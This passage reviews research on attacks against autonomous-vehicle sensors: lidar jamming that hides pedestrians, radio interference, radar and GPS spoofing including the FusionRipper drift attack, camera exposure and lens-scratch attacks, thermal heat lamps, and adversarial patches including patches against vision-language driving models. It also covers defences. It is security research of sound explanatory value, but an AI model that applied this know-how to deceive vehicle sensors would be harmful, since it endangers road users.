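Manufacturers include these features in commercial products, which shows that they take accidental interference seriously, but not how common it is. Neither study measured how often one car's lidar disturbs another's in ordinary traffic, or how often rain, dirt or reflections produce a phantom object. Their success rates apply only once someone attacks, so they can't be compared with the number of accidental errors per kilometre driven.

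### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Removing points for an instant achieves little because a tracker can bridge a short gap, so the attacker has to keep the light on a small moving lidar for many consecutive frames. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree makes the light miss by 1.7 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that finds and follows the lidar automatically, and tested it on a private road.

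A person drove the car past a roadside device at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane and 10 metres from the device. The attack began when the car was up to 110 metres from the device, and the researchers scored the results over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian. They tested two lidars, one with timing randomisation and one with fingerprinting, each with its own detector. The table compares the results at 60 km/h with the detection rates without an attack.

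| Distance to pedestrian | Timing randomisation: detected without attack | Timing randomisation: attack success | Fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
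| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

Between 20 and 40 metres, the first lidar's detector always found the pedestrian without an attack but almost never did under attack. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so it may not stop in time if it detects the pedestrian only within that distance. Higher speed did not weaken the attack. The researchers estimate that the attack had to remove at least 95 per cent of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

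The results for the fingerprinted lidar are harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack and never under attack. At 20 to 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50 per cent success rate at that range is little evidence that the attack had any effect. In the last 10 metres, the reported success rate is lower than the miss rate without an attack, which suggests that the two rates are not directly comparable. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues blame the attack's weaker performance at close range mainly on their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses.

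The columns without an attack also show how often the detectors missed the pedestrian by accident. With a stationary pedestrian and a clear line of sight, one detector missed the pedestrian in about a quarter of measurements at 60 to 70 metres, and the other did so in about half of measurements at 20 to 40 metres. These figures come from particular pairings of lidar and detector, and a vehicle with several sensors might still have detected the pedestrian.

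Accidental reflections also misled the attackers' tracking system during development. One version aimed at a street lamp that was reflecting sunlight, and another followed a false image inside its own camera lens.

The tests with software driving were at much lower speeds. A small development vehicle running an early version of Autoware, with an older lidar, normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The researchers also injected a false wall while a person drove a car at 60 km/h. The wall contained about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it, but the test did not show how driving software would react. The evidence therefore shows that attacks can hide a pedestrian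 from a lidar at road speed and make a self-driven vehicle crash at walking pace, but not that they can make a self-driven vehicle crash at road speed.

Some of the damage from jamming is reversible because the real echo survives. Before a lidar reduces each measurement to a point, it records how the strength of the returning light changes over time. It normally discards this record, called the full waveform, to save storage and bandwidth. Yoshida and colleagues used it to separate real echoes from the attack. Many newer lidars measure in several directions at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the active receivers pick up the same train of pulses, while real echoes differ with the object in each direction. The team trained a neural network to find and mask the shared pattern.

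Tests of the network used a lidar modified to output its full waveform. Jamming cut three detectors' scores to between 0 and 0.7 on a standard 0-to-100 scale, and the network raised them to between about 50 and 69. With the best detector, the system recovered 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73 per cent when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. The driving tests had no attack-free recordings for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the remaining vehicles the detector would have missed without jamming. The method needs an echo in the waveform, so it cannot help if mud has stopped the pulse from leaving the lidar.

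### Interference through the lidar's circuits

An attacker can use radio waves instead of light. Wires inside a lidar can act as antennas and pick up these waves, which then mix with the signals the wires carry. Manufacturers shield and test their products against such interference, but Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, disrupted all five commercial lidars they tried.

The mildest effect was an error of up to about 10 centimetres in each distance. This had little effect in simulation, where five detectors kept at least 92 per cent of their normal precision. Stronger effects included the removal of points, which the researchers observed on all five lidar models. On two of them, they could erase the whole point cloud. They could also inject more than 16,000 false points all the way around a VLP-16, whereas a laser reaches only the side of the lidar that it shines on.

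The interference made points disappear in two ways. At some settings, it swamped the receiver, much as a bright light would. At others, it corrupted the readings of sensors that monitor the lidar's health. One temperature reading swung between −200 and 150 °C when it should have been about 40 °C, and the lidar's fault-handling software responded as designed by marking the points as invalid. Jin and colleagues told the two mechanisms apart by slowly reducing the interference. Points lost because the receiver was swamped came back gradually, while those marked as invalid came back all at once, as soon as the false readings returned to the normal range.

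On two models, the interference also made the motor or mirror mechanism appear to have failed, so the lidar switched itself off. It stayed off until someone restarted it, even after the interference had stopped. The shutdown was a safety mechanism responding correctly to a false fault report, and a real motor fault would trigger it too.

The range is much shorter than with a laser, as the shutdown worked only from 30 to 50 centimetres away and removal from at most 5.5 metres. Jin and colleagues also tried to hide their own car from the lidar of another vehicle driving at less than 10 km/h. The detector missed their car in 436 of 500 frames (87.2 per cent) when they followed the vehicle closely, and in 167 of 200 (83.5 per cent) when the vehicle turned past them at the roadside. They did not test a commercial self-driving vehicle, which would normally have other sensors too.

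### Displacing the vehicle itself

A lidar also helps a vehicle keep track of its own position. Scan-matching software compares each new point cloud with earlier ones and finds the movement that lines them up best. If the walls on both sides appear to have slid back by a metre, the vehicle has probably moved forward by a metre. False points can therefore shift the vehicle's estimated position, even if the detector never reports a phantom object.

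Earlier attacks of this kind worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, such as a long tunnel with uniform walls, where scan matching has little to align even without an attack. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to streets and rooms full of detail. The attack injects a false wall whose shape pulls the position estimate consistently in one direction. The wall moves slowly enough that the matching software does not reject it as an obvious mismatch.

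Nagata and colleagues simulated attacks from 100 locations along each of three recorded routes, using three localisation programs, and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. A stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8 per cent of trials and a moving one in 87.2 per cent. The threshold is demanding, because according to earlier work they cite, an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, could be enough to take a vehicle out of its lane.

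Their indoor physical test used a VLP-16 on a rig resembling a mobile robot, and the attack succeeded in almost all of 100 runs. Those runs repeated the software's calculations on the recorded data with different random starting values, so they were not 100 separate physical attacks. The method also requires a predictable scan pattern. Nagata and colleagues expect timing randomisation or pulse signatures to limit it, so it is mainly a threat to vehicles with older lidars.

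The paper proposes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of motion with one from inertial sensors, which laser light doesn't affect. In simulation, it detected 97 per cent of the spoofing, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. The alarm depends on how much the two estimates differ, so a large accidental error in scan matching could also set it off.

### How a radar measures distance and speed

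Automotive radar sends out a wave whose frequency rises steadily and then starts again from the bottom. Each rise is called a chirp. While an echo is on its way back, the outgoing frequency keeps rising, so the echo returns at a lower frequency than the wave the radar is sending at that moment. The difference between the two, $f_b$, gives the distance:

$$d = \frac{c f_b}{2k},$$

where $k$ is the rate at which the frequency rises. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from a car 30 metres away arrives 0.2 microseconds late and 2 megahertz low.

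To measure speed, the radar compares echoes from a series of chirps. An approaching car moves slightly between chirps, so each echo arrives at a slightly different point in the wave's cycle. The rate of this change gives the car's speed relative to the radar.

A false echo can alter the measured distance and speed because both depend on the frequency and timing of the returning wave. In the example, raising the echo's frequency by 1 megahertz halves the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies, so the car appears to be 15 metres away instead of 30. Changing a radar echo's frequency can make an object appear nearer or farther, whereas delaying a laser pulse can only make it appear farther. The frequency change also alters the echo's position in the wave's cycle from one chirp to the next, which changes the object's apparent speed.

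In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues describe a device that receives a radar's signal, shifts its frequency and sends it back. They can set the false distance and speed separately because a very small shift greatly changes the reported speed but barely affects the reported distance. They also adjust the strength of the echo, since a nearer car should return a stronger one. In outdoor tests, some with moving vehicles, they deceived a commercial radar mounted on a car at distances of up to 100 metres.

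A false object is harder to reject when its speed matches the change in its distance. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021), a prototype made the vehicle ahead appear to brake at 10 metres per second squared. Its measured distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds, as it would in a real emergency stop. Comparing the radar's own distance and speed readings does not reveal the attack, because the readings are consistent with the laws of motion.

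Many early radar attacks were laboratory exercises, including two described in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) in which cables connected the attacker's equipment to the radar. Later systems work through the air and need less prior knowledge. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) covers one that works out an unfamiliar radar's settings from its transmissions and can then add, remove or move objects in its output. It also covers passive attacks, in which reflective or absorbent materials change what the radar detects. Hiding an object by jamming remains difficult at long range because, according to the survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the attacker has to saturate the radar with a strong signal, which weakens with distance. The same survey notes that moving an object convincingly takes an unbroken series of false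 echoes.

Another car's radar can interfere by accident. If its chirps cross the first radar's frequencies at irregular moments, they mostly add noise, which can hide a weak echo such as a pedestrian's. If the two radars have nearly the same pattern and timing, the interference can look like a stable object. Changing the frequency randomly makes such a match unlikely and, as with lidar, also hinders an attacker who has to predict the signal. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* cites a design that uses random frequency changes against both interference and spoofing.

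The protection fails when the false echo is a copy of the radar's own transmission. The device built by Vennam and colleagues returns whatever it receives, so its echo changes when the radar changes its pattern and stops when the radar pauses to listen for intruding signals. Accidental multipath echoes are also copies of the transmission. A radar wave that reaches a car by bouncing off a crash barrier travels a longer path and can make a second, phantom car appear farther away. That echo carries the correct code, and its distance and speed change together as the real car moves.

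## How can cameras be deceived?

A camera records whatever light comes through the lens. It usually sends out no signal of its own, so it can't check for a code in what returns, as a lidar or radar can. An attacker can change the light before it reaches the sensor, change the scene in front of the car, or design a pattern that exploits the neural network that processes the image. Low sun, dirt and odd scenery cause errors in similar ways without an attacker.

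### Light that upsets the exposure

A scene with headlights beside dark tarmac can have a wider range of brightness than a sensor can record in a single exposure. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. Merging relies on the lighting staying the same across the exposures.

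LED lamps violate this assumption in ordinary traffic, because many of them switch on and off too fast for people to notice. A short exposure can fall between two flashes and record a lit traffic light as dark, while a long one records it as bright. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, created the same disagreement deliberately with pulsed light. The energy that the pulses add to exposure $b$ is proportional to

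$$Q_b = E \int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt,$$

where $E$ is the strength of the attacker's light at the camera, $W_b$ is the period when exposure $b$ is open, and $p(t)$ is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The merged image can go wrong when $Q_b$ differs enough between exposures. The attacker needs neither access to the camera nor exact knowledge of when each exposure starts.

The light added by the attack can make the picture darker. In a dim scene filmed by one home security camera, the attack lowered the median brightness from 11.2 to 9.0, while steady light raised it to 68.2 and irregular flashing raised it to 81.5. The camera turned on its own lamp or infrared light, as it would at night, in all ten attack trials, but never under steady light or irregular flashing.

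Other cameras responded differently. Half of the frames from an iPhone were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light, but only a quarter were that much darker than under irregular flashing. Images from two other cameras mainly became brighter. Frames from a camera with HDR switched off rarely went almost black, but more than a quarter lost at least half their brightness, so HDR merging doesn't explain every effect.

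The vehicle test used a parked car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 per cent of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and were surrounded by glare. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an open road and a red one when something blocked the way, but under attack it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the program's internal state, so the missing path does not prove that OpenPilot failed to detect the objects. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was weak in daylight.

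They also tested a filter that discards an exposure with abnormal brightness before the software merges the set. In simulated night scenes, it caught all 756 corrupted exposures and cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. The researchers always corrupted the longest exposure, so the result doesn't cover other cases. They note that abrupt but harmless lighting changes may cause the same kind of inconsistency.

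One remedy for LED flicker is a longer exposure, which is more likely to include a moment when the lamp is on. But it also gives an attacker's pulses more time to enter, which may make the attack easier. AutoSens, which runs conferences on vehicle sensors, says designers must also balance flicker reduction against qualities such as motion blur and low-light performance.

Light from a low sun can also reflect between the surfaces inside the lens, creating bright patches called lens flare, and automatic exposure can darken the rest of the picture to compensate. The sun can produce a misleading shape this way, but only by chance. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes an attack that exploits both effects by projecting patterns into a camera to create false objects or alter real ones.

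### Scratches, dirt and raindrops

Mud on a lens blocks part of the view, and a raindrop bends light and distorts what is behind it. Attackers can also put something on the lens, such as the translucent film with a printed pattern that earlier researchers used. The film affects every image and is easy to find on inspection. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies small scratches, which look like normal wear and have little effect until a bright light hits them. Headlights, or sunlight reflected from a car, then produce a streak across the image.

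The targets were programs that estimate distance from a single camera. One image does not contain enough information to determine distance, so these programs rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. A streak can disturb all these cues.

He and colleagues searched for scratches that would make vehicles in the nuScenes recordings appear closer or farther away, and compared them with similar random scratches. This is a rare direct comparison between an attack and its accidental counterpart. The table gives the average change in estimated distance when they added simulated streaks to the recorded images.

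| Distance program | Time | Random scratches | Designed to bring closer | Designed to push farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

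Designed scratches had larger effects than random ones in every row, although the margin was sometimes small. The random column probably understates the effect of one unlucky scratch, because it averages shifts, and those in opposite directions cancel out. The random scratches also came from the attack's range of shapes, not from a sample of real wear.

A scratch on a lens cannot change, so it must also work on cars the attacker has never seen. On new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the designed scratches kept between 24 and 92 per cent of their effect.

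The physical tests used two stationary cameras side by side, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one. In the strongest case, the estimated distance to an approaching car was about 26 metres through the scratched cover and 20 metres through the clean one. At night with the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the average distance estimate by less than 2 per cent.

Glare alone could be just as harmful. When ordinary headlights pointed straight at the cameras, a detector missed the car in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6 per cent of frames through the clean one. With high beams, it missed the car in every frame through both covers.

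### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras, which companies such as Zoox and Nuro have added to their vehicles, detect pedestrians by their body heat, even in complete darkness. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in how these cameras form images, all of which an ordinary heat lamp can exploit.

The most damaging weakness concerns contrast. A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of intensity levels, but its output image usually has only 256. The camera normally devotes more of these levels to the temperatures that fill most of the scene. If temperatures vary widely, however, this adjustment can stop working, and the camera falls back on a nearly linear scale:

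$$I_{\text{out}} = \alpha \cdot \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}} \cdot 255,$$

where $I$ is the measured intensity of a point, $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest intensities in the scene, and $\alpha$ is a constant for the camera. To see the effect, set $\alpha$ to 1 and treat intensity as proportional to temperature. In a scene that ranges from 20 to 40 °C, a pedestrian whose surface is at 35 °C gets a brightness of 191. If an object at 220 °C enters the view, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 19 and almost disappears into the background. Wherever the object stands in the picture, the effect is the same.

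Ordinary scenes can trigger the fallback without an attacker. At one typical camera setting, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found the conditions it needs in 19, 35 and 61 per cent of the images in three public collections.

The second weakness is in calibration. Every few minutes, the camera estimates its own sensor noise and subtracts it from later images. If a hot object stays in view during calibration, its heat becomes part of the estimate. After the object leaves, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape until the next calibration. Direct sunlight can cause such a patch, and an attacker can create one in the shape of a person. The third weakness is reflection inside the lens. A visible-light camera usually turns such reflections into polygons, but a thermal camera preserves the shape of the heat source.

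The researchers tested three cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h, each with three object detectors. With a heat lamp beside a pedestrian, all three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from one camera. The miss rate was 93 to 100 per cent with another camera and 43 to 78 per cent with the third. In the earlier pedestrian-crossing tests, the team had set the first camera to use the linear scale, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. Calibration patches produced a false pedestrian at least 55 to 92 per cent of the time at 40 km/h, depending on the camera. Lens reflections, tested on one camera, produced a false pedestrian 61 to 100 per cent of the time when the camera stood still and 24 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the detector, when it moved at 2.5 km/h, the highest speed tested. All these tests measured what the detectors reported, not whether a vehicle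 would brake.

Adding a colour camera did not solve the problem. When the researchers inserted the heat lamp's effects into recorded thermal images and left the matching colour images unchanged, one fusion model's pedestrian score dropped by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another's dropped by 0.31.

### Repeating patterns and pictures of objects

Some deceptive scenes require no interference with light or lenses. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from the shift in an object's position between their two images:

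$$Z = \frac{FB}{s},$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $F$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the spacing between the lenses, and $s$ is the shift in pixels. Suppose $FB$ is 84 pixel-metres. A car 12 metres away then shifts by 7 pixels. If vertical stripes on its back repeat every 3 pixels, the two images match just as well at a shift of 4 or 10 pixels, which would put the car at 21 or 8.4 metres.

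Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control which match the software chose. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar. The neural networks had a similar weakness.

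The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer. In a driving test with real equipment, half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. The team ran the tests at up to 40 km/h only in CARLA, a driving simulator.

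A fence with evenly spaced bars can cause the same mistake. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that such errors "can also happen naturally", which makes them a safety problem as well as a security one. The study's largest shifts came from chosen patterns, so they don't measure how often fences mislead cameras on ordinary roads.

Single-camera systems estimate distance from visual cues that a scene can distort. *π-Jack* describes an attack that arranges objects to exploit perspective. The attack increased the average distance error by more than 14 metres and, in simulated driving, led to unsafe lane changes, sudden braking and collisions.

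Pictures of objects can also mislead a camera. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and road signs, and briefly inserted signs into video advertisements. Driver-assistance systems reacted to these images as if they were real. An advertisement that shows a stop sign for artistic reasons presents the same problem. The camera may measure the picture accurately, and the network may correctly identify the stop sign in it. The error is treating the picture as an instruction to traffic, which a check on the light or the lens would not catch.

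### Patterns designed for a neural network

An attacker can also search for an image that a particular network misreads. Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let $y$ be the correct answer, such as "stop sign". The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $f(x+\delta)$ is its answer for the altered image, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets further from $y$. The set $\Delta$ contains the allowed changes, for instance those that change each pixel by at most a small amount. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To force a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", the attacker minimises the loss for that answer instead.

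An attacker who knows the network fully can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the network's answer worse. Otherwise, the attacker can submit many slightly different images and keep adjusting the image towards those that produce worse answers.

This formula covers only one image, but a moving car sees a printed pattern from many positions. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 60 centimetres wide covers 60 pixels at 10 metres and only 12 at 50 metres, so fine details that matter nearby blur together farther away. The viewing angle, shadows and motion blur also change, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The attacker therefore searches for a pattern $p$ that works on average:

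$$\max_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x,p)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $P$ is the set of printable patterns, $T$ is a range of viewing conditions, and $t(x,p)$ is the scene with the pattern in it under one of those conditions. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over conditions drawn from $T$. A pattern can do well on this average and still fail at some distances, which gives a tracker a chance to recover the object.

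Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, cites this experiment as evidence that such attacks work in the physical world. The classifier received images already cropped to the sign, so the experiment did not test whether a complete driving system would find the sign or how it would react. Fading or graffiti can also make a sign hard to read, but Eykholt and colleagues placed the stickers to produce a specific wrong reading.

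A permanent sticker affects every passing car that uses a vulnerable network, but more recent designs are selective. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that works only when a distant laser activates it, so an attacker can choose which car to affect. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes distorted images that deceive a camera from a particular viewpoint, and tests them in the CARLA simulator. Testers who drive past a sign a few times could miss either kind of attack.

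### Driving models that combine vision and language

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Dolphins and OmniDrive as examples that can explain their driving decisions in words. An explanation does not by itself protect against a deceptive pattern, because the model generates it from the same altered image.

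*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested printed-style patches on several camera-only models in the CARLA simulator. One scenario aimed to hide pedestrians on a crossing from the model, and the other aimed to alter its steering on a highway. The attack improved the patch by trial and error, without using the models' internal details. In the closed-loop simulation, each decision moved the car and changed the next image, so the test could capture mistakes that build up during a drive. The test did not involve real printing, cameras or vehicles.

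*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked a related group of systems, end-to-end planners that generate several possible paths and score them. It used recorded drives from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In one drive, the driving score of the planner that resisted patches best fell by 10.2 per cent. That planner had been trained on artificially altered images, but it remained highly vulnerable when the attacker could change the image digitally. Another planner lost at most 3.3 per cent to patches across all the recordings but also did badly against digital changes. The paper concludes that this planner appeared strong because the attack was limited to a single patch that had to work everywhere, not because the planner was generally robust.

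### Average robustness and worst cases

Researchers usually measure resistance to accidental image damage with corruption benchmarks. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of simulated damage, including noise, motion blur, snow and fog, to a standard set of test photographs at five levels of severity. Michaelis and colleagues adapted the idea to object detection in the same year and included street scenes. Their main measure was the average score

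$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's score for corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Standard detectors fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of their performance on clean images.

Corruption benchmarks average a detector's scores across different kinds of image damage, which can hide a complete failure. A detector that scores 60 under fourteen kinds of damage and zero in fog still averages 56. The benchmarks also give rare and common conditions equal weight, and they usually score images one at a time, so they don't show whether missed detections come in a row. The adversarial formula instead uses the worst allowed change, however unlikely that change would be by accident.

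Research on defences has a similar gap. Only 79 of the 237 works that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed were specifically about autonomous systems, and the rest were about computer vision in general.

### Does resistance to attacks help in bad weather?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that adversarial examples and ordinary errors in noisy images are closely connected. Suppose random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects every pixel value of an image, and the network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

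$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At an error rate of 1 per cent, $r$ is about $2.33\sigma$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so typical random noise moves it a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or $388\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise seldom causes an error because almost all of it points in harmless directions, whereas an attacker can choose the harmful one.

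The distances Ford and colleagues measured in real image classifiers were close to this prediction. Their result implies that a network cannot resist small adversarial changes well unless it also makes very few errors in random noise. In their experiments, training on noisy images improved resistance to small attacks. Adversarial training, which teaches the network to correctly classify new adversarial examples generated throughout training, improved resistance to noise.

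Adversarial training helped with some kinds of image damage but made performance worse in simulated fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues (2019) traced this to the scale of the changes. Noise alters fine detail, so training against it leads a network to rely more on broad variations in brightness, which fog and low contrast disrupt.

Taori and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, gave little or no robustness to natural differences between photo collections. Kireev and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training could be a strong defence against common corruptions if the image changes allowed during training were small enough. Strong protection against one attack can therefore reduce performance in some weather, while milder training may help with both.

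Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers that label single photographs, not from detectors exposed to patches, glare or heat on the road. In the thermal-camera study, one detector's scores fell more gradually than the others' as the heat source got hotter, though its pedestrian score still dropped below 0.1 when the source was hot enough. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suspect that training with varied brightness and contrast slowed the decline.

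The stereo-camera researchers changed the software instead of adding more training examples. According to the University of Florida, they changed the conventional matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing an incorrect distance, and they modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. A check for ambiguous matches can apply to the repeated pattern of a fence as well as to an attacker's projection, because it doesn't depend on who made the pattern.

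## How can false position signals and falsified data links mislead a vehicle?

A vehicle measures the road with lidar, radar and cameras, but it also uses information from elsewhere, such as satellite signals that give its position and radio messages about objects its own sensors can't see. The sensors' measurements pass through cables and software before the perception programs receive them. An attacker can falsify any of this information without changing anything on the road, and ordinary faults can corrupt it too.

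### Position from signal travel times

A navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which it sent the signal. The signal takes roughly 70 milliseconds to arrive, and the receiver multiplies this travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Because the receiver's clock is never exactly right, the distance it measures to satellite $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b,$$

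where $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the clock error. The position has three coordinates, which makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a distance by 300 metres.

If every satellite signal arrives late by the same amount, a GPS receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock, and the calculated position stays correct. The position changes when the delays differ between satellites. A spoofer therefore imitates several satellites at once, timing the signals as a receiver somewhere else would measure them. The imitations are stronger than the real signals, so the receiver locks onto them. Civilian GPS lacks the signal authentication that would expose the imitations, as *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) explains.

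Tall buildings can also delay the signals unequally. If a building blocks the direct path from one satellite and the receiver picks up an echo that has travelled 30 metres further, the measured distance to that satellite is 30 metres too long and the computed position shifts. This is called multipath. With more than four satellites, the receiver can often detect the error because the distances don't all fit a single position, but a spoofer who imitates all the satellites can make the distances consistent.

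A tunnel blocks satellite positioning signals completely, and a jammer has much the same effect, but it can appear anywhere, while a tunnel's location is known from the map. The vehicle can continue on its inertial sensors, but their errors build up. If nothing corrects it, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after a minute. Matching lidar scans to a map can correct this drift.

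Jamming and spoofing affect every vulnerable receiver within range, whether or not it is the target. Shen, Won and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. A car near such a transmitter could also lose its position. A driver who jams the tracking device in a company van can disrupt nearby cars without meaning them any harm.

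### How a slow drift passes the outlier test

Self-driving systems usually combine satellite positions with inertial and lidar data, most often in a Kalman filter. The filter tracks the vehicle's estimated position and the uncertainty of that estimate. In Apollo's version, inertial readings update the estimate 200 times a second. Positions found by matching lidar scans to a map correct it five times a second, and satellite positions correct it once a second.

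For the vehicle's sideways position alone, each correction is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z-x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $x$ is the current estimate, $z$ is the new measurement, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of the two. The less certain the estimate is compared with the measurement, the further the measurement moves it. Before each correction, the software tests whether the measurement is an outlier, which it is if

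$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841.$$

A sound measurement should exceed this limit only about one time in twenty.

Suppose $P$ is 0.01 square metres and $R$ is 0.03. A false satellite position 2 metres to the side scores 100, and the filter rejects it. One 30 centimetres to the side scores 2.25, so it passes and moves the estimate by 7.5 centimetres. If nothing corrects the estimate and its uncertainty returns to the same level, the next false position can be 37.5 centimetres from the truth and pass with the same score. Repeating this many times can move the estimate a long way without any single false position failing the test.

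Normally the lidar corrects the error between satellite readings. To test this protection, Shen, Won and colleagues took a four-minute recording of real driving and searched for the sequence of ten false satellite positions that would shift the position estimate furthest from each starting point. In 76 per cent of cases, even that sequence couldn't shift the estimate by 0.895 metres, the distance they calculated would take a car off an ordinary road. In 14 per cent, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. The estimate had drifted so far that the correct lidar positions failed the outlier test, and the filter followed the false satellite positions. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

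Ordinary sensor errors made the take-over possible. In a synthetic drive without noise, the false positions never shifted the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres. In the real recording, take-overs were strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter or in the lidar position. In the example above, raising $P$ to 0.09 lets a false position 60 centimetres away pass the test and move the estimate by 45 centimetres. Rain, fog or an outdated map can make lidar matching less reliable, so an accidental fault that is harmless by itself may leave the vehicle open to attack.

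The attack built on this finding, FusionRipper, waits for a period of high uncertainty and then increases the false offset quickly. The controller steers to cancel the apparent error, so a car whose estimated position drifts right moves left. Shen, Won and colleagues tested the attack on six recordings, for up to two minutes at a time. With the most effective settings, the error was large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts, and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 per cent. When they chose the settings in advance, the success rates averaged 84.2 and 80.7 per cent respectively.

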